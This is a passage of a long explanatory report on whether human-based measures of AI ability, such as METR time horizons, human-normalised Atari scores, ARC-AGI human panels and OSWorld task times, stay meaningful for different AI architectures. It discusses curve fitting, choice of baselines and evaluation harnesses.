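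METR also tried other curves. One capped the success rate at 99.5%, on the grounds that people fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Some approached 0% and 100% much more slowly than the standard curve, and others had no fixed shape and followed the data. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Across recent models, they lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

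METR compared these alternatives by removing one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining tasks and predicting the results on the missing family. Using one slope for every model gave the most accurate predictions on both of METR's measures of error. The suite is apparently too small to estimate a separate slope for each model without adding more noise than information. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8 hours and 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. Its 80% horizon is then about a fifth of its 50% horizon, similar to the ratio for earlier models, instead of about a tenth with its own slope.

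A shared slope also makes comparisons simpler, because systems then rank in the same order at every success rate. When slopes differ, the order can change. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Another with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 1.2 has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes, so it ranks below the first system at 50% and above it at 80%.

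The shared slope works well because the language models' true slopes seem to be similar, but another architecture's slope might differ. If a new system became unreliable more slowly as tasks got longer, imposing the language models' slope would hide an important fact about it. Sharing a slope also makes each system's horizon depend partly on the results of all the others, which the standard method avoids. For an unfamiliar design, it would be safer to fit a separate slope and accept the wider margin of error.

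METR concluded that most reasonable changes lower the latest 50% horizons but keep them inside the published intervals, which are very wide. It considers the statistics a smaller source of uncertainty than the choice of tasks and the fact that human time is a very imperfect guide to difficulty for AI. In a separate note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for recording human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. It considers consistency more important than which convention is used. This is reasonable for comparing models over time, but less so for readers who want to know what a 12-hour horizon means in practice.

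### Why the scale stops

METR's 16-hour warning follows from the range of its tasks. The January suite has no task longer than 30 hours, which is less than twice 16 hours. With the slope from the worked example, a system with a 16-hour horizon would pass about 37% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 40-hour horizon would pass 56%. The second system would pass more than half the tasks at every length in the suite, so its horizon could be estimated only by extending the curve beyond the data.

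Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is so expensive that METR relies on estimates for most of the longest ones. Work that nobody has finished, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics, has no human completion time at all. If a machine solves the problem first, nobody will know how long a person would have taken. A researcher could estimate the time, but no one could check the estimate. The scale is therefore poor at measuring abilities that people lack. If two systems can do everything in the suite, and one can also solve problems that no expert has solved, their horizons will be the same. An architecture with very unhuman strengths could be much more capable than its horizon suggests.

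### Would a system that matched people have an infinite horizon?

Arguably, the scale must break down even with unlimited tasks. A task has a measured human time only if someone has completed it. A system able to do whatever people can do could complete every such task, whether it took a person an hour or ten years. Its success rate would never drop to 50%, so it would have no finite horizon. If AI reaches that level on a particular date, horizons must become infinite by then. Exponential growth can't reach infinity by any date, so growth would have to become faster than exponential first.

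The formula shows how that could happen without any sudden leap in ability. The 50% horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*, so if the slope *b* falls steadily towards zero, the horizon on the chart rises faster and faster, without limit. Suppose the system in the worked example, which has a two-hour horizon, keeps its 98% success rate on one-minute tasks. If its slope halves from 0.6 to 0.3, its horizon rises to 240 hours. If the slope falls to 0.2, the horizon becomes 28,800 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work.

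The argument's weak point is the phrase "able to do". A horizon describes how often a system succeeds. A machine that perfectly imitated one of METR's baseliners would fail on long tasks as often as that person does, so its horizon would be finite. An infinite horizon would require a system that succeeds more often than not at every task *any* person has completed, including tasks only one expert in a hundred can do. No individual comes close to that, so a system could match a skilled professional at everything without having an infinite horizon.

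This reply is convincing when applied to a contractor with a day to solve an unfamiliar problem, but less so for a permanent employee with colleagues and months to spare, whose success rate might fall very slowly as projects get longer. Nobody has measured that success rate, because it would mean giving many people the same month-long projects and recording how many they finished. Without that measurement, the trend in horizons is a weak basis for predicting when AI will match people at long projects.

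Cotra suspects that the concept may start to break down much earlier, at several weeks of work. A month-long project is much easier to divide between people than an hour of debugging, and a project that takes several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces done by different people. If so, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing the work among themselves. Their measured horizon could then rise very quickly without any single agent getting better at long tasks.

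Cotra doubts that this would work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. But even partial success would be a problem for the scale, because METR excludes work that people can easily split into independent parts. There may be few suitable tasks longer than a few weeks, in which case a one-year horizon would mean little for any architecture.

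One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one engineer several months might take a team a few weeks, while a one-hour bug fix that can't be split up would still take an hour. The scale would then more closely reflect the work that can't be divided. But timing each task would require hiring a team, which would cost far more than hiring one expert.

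## Scores relative to people, and their use on systems that are not language models

Comparing AI scores with human scores avoids the expense of timing people on long projects. Researchers have also used this method for longer than human task times, and on a wider range of systems. They have given the same tests to people and to game-playing programs, small puzzle-solving networks and a program with no neural network. The results are the best available evidence on how well a human scale works when the architecture changes.

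### The human-normalised score

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the usual formula:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In an imaginary Atari game, random button-pressing earns 200 points, a human tester earns 4,200 and an AI agent earns 8,200. The agent beats random play by twice as much as the human does, so its score is 200%. Points aren't comparable between games, but these percentages let researchers summarise dozens of games in one figure.

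The percentages can mislead if the tester did badly. Had the tester earned only 220 points, an agent with 400 would score 1,000%. A few such games can dominate an average, so the median across games is usually more informative. Points don't always reflect skill either. In Atlantis, a good agent never loses, so its points depend mainly on how long it may play. They are about six times as high with a 30-minute limit as with a 5-minute one, according to Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*

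### Atari agents and the choice of human

The score became popular in 2015 with the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that learns a game by trial and error, an approach called reinforcement learning. DQN received only the screen's pixels and the game score. Across 49 games, it played at about the level of a professional games tester, whose scores became the standard human baseline.

Later agents had much higher averages, but their scores varied widely between games. The two best agents of 2019, MuZero and R2D2, beat the baseline on 51 and 52 of 57 games. They could exceed 1,000% on one game and learn almost nothing on another. In Skiing, for example, the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run, so an agent can't easily tell which move was the mistake. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn any points. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues,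 2020) added a controller that adjusts how much the agent explores and how strongly it values later rewards. It was the first agent of this kind to beat the baseline on all 57 games.

A human-normalised score reflects how well a trained agent plays but not how quickly it learned, although learning speed is one of the largest differences between such agents and people. In the game Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 points after a billion frames of play and about 253,000 after 90 billion, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). At 60 frames per second, 90 billion frames is more than 47 years of continuous play. A newer agent, MEME, reached about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play.

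The choice of human matters even more. Google Research describes the person behind the standard baseline as a professional tester, while Toromanoff and colleagues label the same scores a beginner baseline. Both descriptions may be fair, since a professional game tester need not be an expert at Atari. Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the tester's scores with world records, which they found for 58 games. On the scale based on the tester's scores, the median world record was about 4,400%.

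They then rescored Rainbow, a strong agent that combines six improvements to DQN. Its median score fell from about 200% when measured against the tester to 4.2% when measured against the records, and it beat the record in only two games. In the imaginary game above, a world record of 160,200 points would similarly reduce the agent's score from 200% to 5%.

One objection to scoring agents against human records is that a record is the best run by the best player, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged each agent's score over 100 games. Even the record holder would probably average less than 100% on that scale. Record holders also often played for hours, while researchers usually stopped agents after 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, removing the time limit raised its median only from 2.6% to 2.8%.

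Badia and colleagues treated the standard human baseline as a mark of reasonable performance and acknowledged that it may understate what people can do. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) collected human records for all 57 games and argued that agents remained far from superhuman. The scores are consistent with both views, because Agent57 outplayed the tester who set the baseline on every game, but that is weak evidence of how it compares with the best players.

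Changing the human baseline can also change which of two systems has the higher average score. Suppose a human tester scores 100 points above random play in each of two games, while the human record is 10,000 points above random play in the first and 200 in the second. Agent A scores 1,000 points above random play in the first game and 50 in the second, and agent B scores 100 and 200. Against the tester, A averages 525% and B 150%. Against the records, A averages 17.5% and B 50.5%. The agents' order within each game stays the same, but the choice of human changes how much each game counts toward the average. This choice matters much more when the agents have different strengths.

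### Ratings from direct play

Chess players can be rated without choosing a human baseline. Under the Elo system, a player's rating rises after wins and falls after losses, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. If a player is rated *d* points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

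People and engines can share this scale as long as enough games connect them. The calculation uses only game results, so it works the same way for a program with hand-written rules for judging positions and for a neural network that taught itself. The scale also extends above the human level, because engines stronger than any person can still be rated by playing one another.

A chess rating predicts only chess results. A grandmaster and an engine with the same rating should score about equally over a long match, but the grandmaster can also teach a class or learn a new card game. We expect this from what we know about people, not from the rating. Rating by direct play also requires a contest, and most work isn't one. Two engineers who fix the same bug are not opponents, so testers have to compare each with a fixed standard.

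### ARC-AGI and its human panels

In 2019, the researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a test meant to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and no two use the same rule. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, people take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

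The foundation intends every version to be easy for people and hard for AI, according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It had more than 400 untrained people try the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to check that people could solve each one. It often describes its tests as 100% solvable by people, which means that at least one person on the panel solved each puzzle, not that a typical person would get full marks.

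ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has up to seven kinds of action, but is not told the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first encounter with it.

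### Counting actions instead of minutes

A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number did. METR's human times also leave out people who failed. The level score is the square of the ratio of the baseline to the system's number of actions. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The official scorer caps the result at 115%, according to *VISTA* (2026), which used the scorer in October.

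Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels but fails the fifth scores 67%. If it uses twice as many actions as the baseline on those four levels, it scores 17%.

This score penalizes a system for learning by trial and error during the test, which the Atari score does not. It does not penalize years of earlier practice on other games, or thinking between moves. More thinking can raise the score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.6% at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum. The human testers could also think between moves without penalty, so the comparison with them is reasonable. An architecture that learned mainly by acting would score lower than one that could work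 out the game by thinking, even if both learned equally fast in minutes.

Systems of very different design have taken this test. In a 2025 preview contest, a small image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning won with 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen and searched for a winning sequence. When the full test came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the games were different, but the small network made progress without a language model's abilities.

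Language models then improved very quickly, partly because testers changed how they ran the models. The foundation had planned to test models without a scaffold, which it calls a harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games when it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture in mathematics. The official setup had discarded the model's earlier reasoning between moves. With that reasoning kept and long histories condensed, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

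ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from two setups. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give these scores for three recent models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
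| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the earlier Astra model's jump from 62.7% to 99.9%. But the human testers remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that lets the model do the same is arguably closer to the human conditions. The Standard harness has the advantage of being identical for every company's models. With a new architecture, conditions identical to those for other models could be much less comparable to the human ones, and evaluators would have to choose between the two.

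### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau presented in *Less is More* (October 2025), is the clearest case of a very different system matching language models on a test with a human baseline. It has about 7 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), compared with 671 billion for the language model DeepSeek R1. It simplifies the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which learned hard puzzles from about a thousand examples without first training on text (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026).

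The model has a single network of two layers. It starts with a guess at the answer grid and a set of working numbers. The network revises the working numbers six times, using the puzzle and the current guess, and then revises the guess. It repeats this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Training compares the guess with the correct answer after every round, so the model learns to improve a poor guess instead of having to be right at once. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and one wrong piece can make the whole grid wrong.

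Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the ARC version only on ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones. Training included 1,000 recoloured, rotated, flipped or shifted copies of each puzzle and took about three days on four high-end graphics chips. At test time, the model answers many altered versions of a puzzle and submits the most common answers. Because it learns a separate identifying code for each puzzle, it has to train on a puzzle's example pairs before it can attempt that puzzle, whereas a person only has to look at them.

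The table compares two versions of the model with language models of the time. The ARC scores are based on up to two tries per puzzle, and the Tiny Recursive Model's scores are for the public evaluation sets.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard sudoku | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 28.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
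| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% | – | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model, with attention | 44.6% | 7.8% | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, without attention | 29.6% | 2.4% | 87.4% | 0% |

Most language models relate distant parts of their input through a mechanism called attention. With attention, the tiny model beat all of these language models except Grok 4 on both ARC tests. These successes are real because the model produced correct grids for puzzles whose answers it had not seen. ARC Prize gave the paper its top paper award for 2025.

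On ARC-AGI-1, the tiny model scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their abilities were very different. Gemini was not trained only for grid puzzles and could also summarise a contract or write a program, while the tiny model could do neither. The tiny model can't read instructions, and it gives one fixed answer to each input even when several would be right. Its sudoku and maze results came from separately trained copies, so no single copy achieved all the reported scores. The model couldn't take METR's tests, so it has no meaningful time horizon.

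Some of the differences favoured the tiny model. Three of the language models scored zero on hard sudoku and mazes, while the tiny model learned both tasks from about a thousand examples each. The impression that language models like Gemini were more generally intelligent would have misled a buyer who needed a maze solver. The ARC-AGI-1 score was too narrow to show the advantages of either kind of model.

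### The same score from different designs

The gap between the tiny model's score and its general ability need not come from its unusual network, because a fairly ordinary design can produce the same gap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that was trained from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half. It reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that what a system learned from matters at least as much as its design. A language model trained on a large share of the world's writing has to solve the puzzles with general skills, which a network trained only on the puzzles lacks.

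Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that searches for short programs to turn each puzzle's first grid into its second. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. That is above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.9%, but it doesn't imply that AlexNot could replace Gemini at office work.

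For language models, ARC scores have been a much better guide to wider ability, though still a loose one. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits ARC-AGI-1 with detecting the arrival of models that reason before they answer, and ARC-AGI-2 with tracking the progress that led to useful coding agents. But on ARC Prize's current list, Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, close to Claude Fable 5.2's 98.5%, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where Fable scores 81.2% even on the Standard harness.

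ARC Prize handles the problem by separating systems according to how they were developed. Its leaderboard labels contest entries as purpose-built, and the official ARC-AGI-3 ranking is for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the test. This is sensible, but it requires ARC Prize to know more than a system's results. If a purpose-built system and a general-purpose model both score 60%, the foundation will treat only the general-purpose model's score as evidence of general intelligence. If a secretive company released a new architecture, outsiders might not know which kind of system it was.

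Human baselines therefore work for comparing test performance across very different architectures, provided that everyone knows who the humans were and how much practice each side had. But matching a human score doesn't show that a system has the other abilities we would expect in a person with that score. Someone who can solve unfamiliar grid puzzles can almost certainly follow spoken instructions and learn a simple job, because those abilities occur together in people. They occur together less reliably in language models and not at all in the Tiny Recursive Model, so a new system would have to be tested for each of them directly.

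## Do tasks that take people longer prove harder for AI?

Unlike a score relative to people, a time horizon makes sense only if the system generally fails more often on tasks that take people longer. A system that passed half the tasks at every length would have no meaningful time horizon, however useful it was.

The assumption has two parts, which Nguyen and Fithian call predictiveness and comparability. Predictiveness means that testers can use a task's human time to predict, though not exactly, whether the system will pass it. Two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty as long as one-hour tasks are easier on average than four-hour ones. Comparability means that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty. On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so both should represent the same amount of progress.

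A scale can have predictiveness without comparability. School years rank children's reading ability roughly correctly, but a child's reading improves far more between ages six and seven than between fifteen and sixteen. Predictiveness is enough to rank AI systems, but a claim about how fast they are improving also needs comparability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) compares the ideal scale to a thermometer, on which one more degree is always the same amount hotter, and argues that no measure of AI capability is like this.

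### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested both properties on METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks in 79 families and 26 language models. METR's standard calculation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could be steep in some places and flat in others as long as difficulty never fell as tasks got longer. All 26 systems share the same curve, and each has its own number for ability:

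log-odds of success = ability − slope × difficulty at that human time

The second model adds item response theory. In it, each task has its own difficulty, which can be above or below the curve, so a particular one-hour task can be easier than a typical 20-minute one. Tasks in the same family can share part of this deviation.

The second model also accounts for the fact that a system's repeated runs on one task tend to have the same outcome. If the runs were independent and each succeeded at the rate predicted from human time, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. In the data, 83% were. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on six different tasks.

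Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by dividing the task families into five groups, fitting each model to four of them and predicting the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. The baseline, a straight-line model with one slope for all AI systems, had already predicted better than METR's standard method in METR's own tests. Both new models got better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the margin of error was too wide to show a difference, and for the strongest systems, all three models gave nearly the same curve.

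Across METR's whole suite, human time predicts difficulty well. The fitted curve is close to a straight line below 2 minutes and above 30, but it is almost flat in between, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for a language model than one that takes 3 minutes.

An invented example shows how this affects comparisons. Three-minute tasks have a difficulty of 2.0 on the log-odds scale, 30-minute tasks 2.3 and five-hour tasks 5.0, with a slope of 1. The table gives the success rates of three systems.

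| 50% horizon | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 43% | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 57% | 50% | 6% |
| 5 hours | 95% | 94% | 50% |

The second system has ten times the horizon of the first, but its success rate is at most seven percentage points higher on any of these tasks. The third system, which has ten times the horizon of the second, almost never fails the 30-minute tasks that the second fails half the time. So a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to make than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons grew through the easier range between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025, so some of that growth was probably a smaller advance than METR's chart suggests.

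The flat stretch might come from language models or from the tasks METR happened to choose at those lengths. Testing models on a second suite of tasks, or testing a very different kind of system, would help tell which.

### Why the ability numbers match METR's plot

Nguyen and Fithian found that the straight line was wrong, but their chart of progress still almost exactly matched METR's. To make it, they took the ability numbers from their second model and stretched them to fit METR's axis. The ability numbers accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, and were visibly closer to METR's figures than the horizons from the same model were.

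This can happen because a horizon is an ability converted into time. With a straight line, the conversion only rescales the numbers, so a chart of horizons is also a chart of abilities. But wherever a curved line is flat, a small difference in ability becomes a large difference in time. METR's method avoids that distortion. It also estimates each system's ability from all its tasks, which range from a few seconds to 30 hours, and the flat stretch is a small part of that range.

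METR's plot may therefore be a good chart of language models' ability at software work, with time labels that are somewhat wrong in the middle. The exponential trend still holds, at least as a trend in ability. But Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the true curve isn't straight, the plotted numbers shouldn't be called time horizons.

The curve came from 26 language models, and an AI with another architecture could need a different one. It might succeed equally often at one-hour and ten-hour tasks, but much less often at ten-minute tasks than at one-minute ones. Applying the language models' curve to its results would then give a time horizon that predicted its successes poorly.

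Fitting a new curve would be difficult at first, because item response theory requires results from many systems. With only one system of the new kind, testers could still plot its success rate at each task length and see any stretch where the rate stayed flat or rose. But they would have only a few runs on each task and no similar systems to compare it with, so they could not easily tell whether the pattern was general to the architecture or peculiar to that system.

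Even for language models, the curve is known only up to the longest tasks in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could turn flat or steep again beyond that.

*BRIDGE* (2026) converts in the opposite direction. It estimates task difficulty from AI models' results, calibrates those estimates against known human times, and predicts human times for new benchmarks without new human studies. This would make labeling tasks far cheaper. However, these labels measure difficulty for existing AI models, expressed in minutes, so they would lose the fixed reference point that makes human time attractive for judging a new architecture.

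### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's suite is nearly all software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar calculation to nine existing benchmarks, using mostly public scores. The horizons for science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and software tasks were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months, with contest mathematics doubling about every three.

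In visual computer use, agents operate ordinary programs and websites, often by looking at the screen and clicking. The best horizons there were around two minutes, about 50 times shorter than in the other domains, but they were growing at a similar rate. On OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks, more than 75% of the failures its makers had sampled involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking a button takes a person about a second, so human task time doesn't predict this kind of failure.

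METR had only each agent's overall score on OSWorld, so it did not test whether longer tasks were harder. It assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, using a slope of 0.6 for each doubling in length, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score. If the true slope were much flatter, the horizon could be very different, so METR calls the OSWorld estimate highly uncertain.

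The human times were also approximate. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For competitive programming, he estimated 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, using rules of thumb from past interview practice. AI success fell very steeply as human time rose on those problems, but METR thought that the hard ones were probably harder in ways that the extra minutes didn't capture.

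Tesla's driving system was the slowest to improve, with a doubling time of about 20 months. It is also a useful case because it isn't a language model. METR counted an hour of driving without driver intervention as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between interventions from a volunteer website and converted miles to minutes at 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied by 0.69 to get the time by which half of all drives would have failed, assuming a constant failure rate.

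Fortune (2025) reported in July that the website's data showed a critical intervention about every 340 miles. Split equally between city and highway, that distance takes 8.5 hours to drive, which gives a horizon of about 5.9 hours by METR's method. But this calculation assumes a constant rate of interventions, which makes long drives harder than short ones by definition, so the result can't show whether human time predicts difficulty for this kind of system.

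### Videos, prices and science questions

METR found that some measures of task length barely predicted success. On one video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos 30 to 60 minutes long. At that rate, its accuracy would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes.

The long videos may have contained a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video someone needs to see to answer the question. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the interval ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so the result is consistent with no relation.

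These findings are weaker evidence against human time as a predictor of difficulty than they appear. A viewer can skip to the right moment in a video, so its length doesn't measure how long a person needs to answer a question about it. METR could not find human completion times for the questions, and those times might have predicted difficulty better. OpenAI's o1 was not significantly worse at the expensive jobs in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices, but the same caution applies. Price ought to reflect the hours of work, but a client might also pay more for urgency or a rare skill.

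The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, are more troubling because its time ratings come from experts. Human time seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The data were noisy and covered a narrow range of times, but they suggest that the relation between human time and difficulty can change as AI models improve, even within one domain. METR excluded cases from its main analysis when doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than about 28%, because a horizon calculated from such a weak relation would mean little.

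### How the domains looked in 2026

The original OSWorld tasks are now close to solved. They took people a median of about two minutes each, and the people in the original study completed 72% of them. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced them with 108 much longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts scattered across emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them. Steel.dev reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, fully completed 41.7%, though with modified tasks and grading. With partial credit, Fable scored 77.9%. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

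METR's method for overall scores would turn Fable's 41.7% into a horizon of about an hour, up from around two minutes in March 2025, which is five doublings in roughly a year and a half. On METR's newer suite, the latest models can finish checkable tasks that take people about a working week, so the horizon for computer use may still be tens of times shorter. This is only a rough guide because the tasks and grading differ so much between the two years.

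*OSWorld 2.0* also directly compares how hard tasks are for people and for AI agents. It classes a task as easy for people if it took under 30 minutes and hard if it took over two hours. A task is easy for agents if five models averaged more than 70% of the available credit and hard if they averaged less than 30%.

| Human time | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
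| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for agents, so human time partly predicted difficulty. But only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were easy for agents. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, while the agent studies a screenshot, decides where to click and misses because the advertisement has moved. An agent built to watch the screen continuously might not have this problem, and the task would then be as easy for it as the human time suggests.

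*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that findings about time horizons on software tasks transfer only partly to computer use. This seems right, although fewer than a third of the tasks took people under an hour, and the tasks were chosen to include difficulties like the moving advertisement. Task length mattered a great deal when only full completions counted. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes.

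In mathematics, many of the tests that METR might have used to measure a time horizon are now too easy for AI. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. With so few failures, that test offers little evidence of how long tasks would have to be before the success rate fell.

The driving data have become harder to interpret. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* charts the volunteer reports up to May 2026. The distance between critical interventions appeared to rise about twentyfold with version 14.1 of Tesla's software, then fell almost to its earlier level with version 14.2. At a doubling every 20 months, a twentyfold improvement would take about seven years. A gain this large that almost vanished with the next version may be due more to who was reporting, or where they drove, than to better driving. METR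 had already warned that owners might use the system mainly where they knew it would work well.

### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. It examines whether AI automates work in sudden waves, going quickly from failure to success on tasks of a certain length, or improves on tasks of all lengths together, like a rising tide. The answer depends on how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. If it falls steeply, a small improvement in AI raises success a lot within a narrow range of task lengths, while if it falls gradually, the same improvement raises success a little at every length.

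They started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. GPT-4 selected the roughly 63% of tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long, that included all the necessary information. Language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in no more than 700 words.

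Mertens and colleagues recruited people online who had worked in the relevant occupation for at least six months. Each participant saw five models' answers to one example without being told that the answers came from AI. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits, and reported how long the task would take a person. After discarding about 43% of the data in quality checks and collecting replacements, the researchers had 60,845 ratings of 41 models on 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The median task took 2.75 hours.

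Overall, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits. Success fell slowly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a 60% success rate down to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's original data, they found a fall of 1.08, which would take 60% down to 34%. METR's separate curves for each model are steeper still, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, or about 2 per tenfold increase.

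The relation also varied between job families. The slope was −0.39 for personal care and service, −0.34 for architecture and engineering and −0.29 for computer and mathematical work. In half of the 22 job families, including healthcare practitioners and legal work, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of these families had few ratings, so a modest slope could have gone undetected, but healthcare practitioners had more than 5,000.

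A time horizon is of little use when the slope is this flat. The fitted curve for all 41 models predicts 63% success on one-hour tasks, 57% on ten-hour tasks and 50% on tasks of about 100 hours. These models, some from 2023, would therefore have a 50% horizon of two and a half working weeks, and raising their success rate by about seven points would multiply that horizon by ten. The horizon depends just as much on the success rate required. The best models of mid-2024 had a 60% horizon of about 1.5 hours, but the 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes, even for the best models of 2025.

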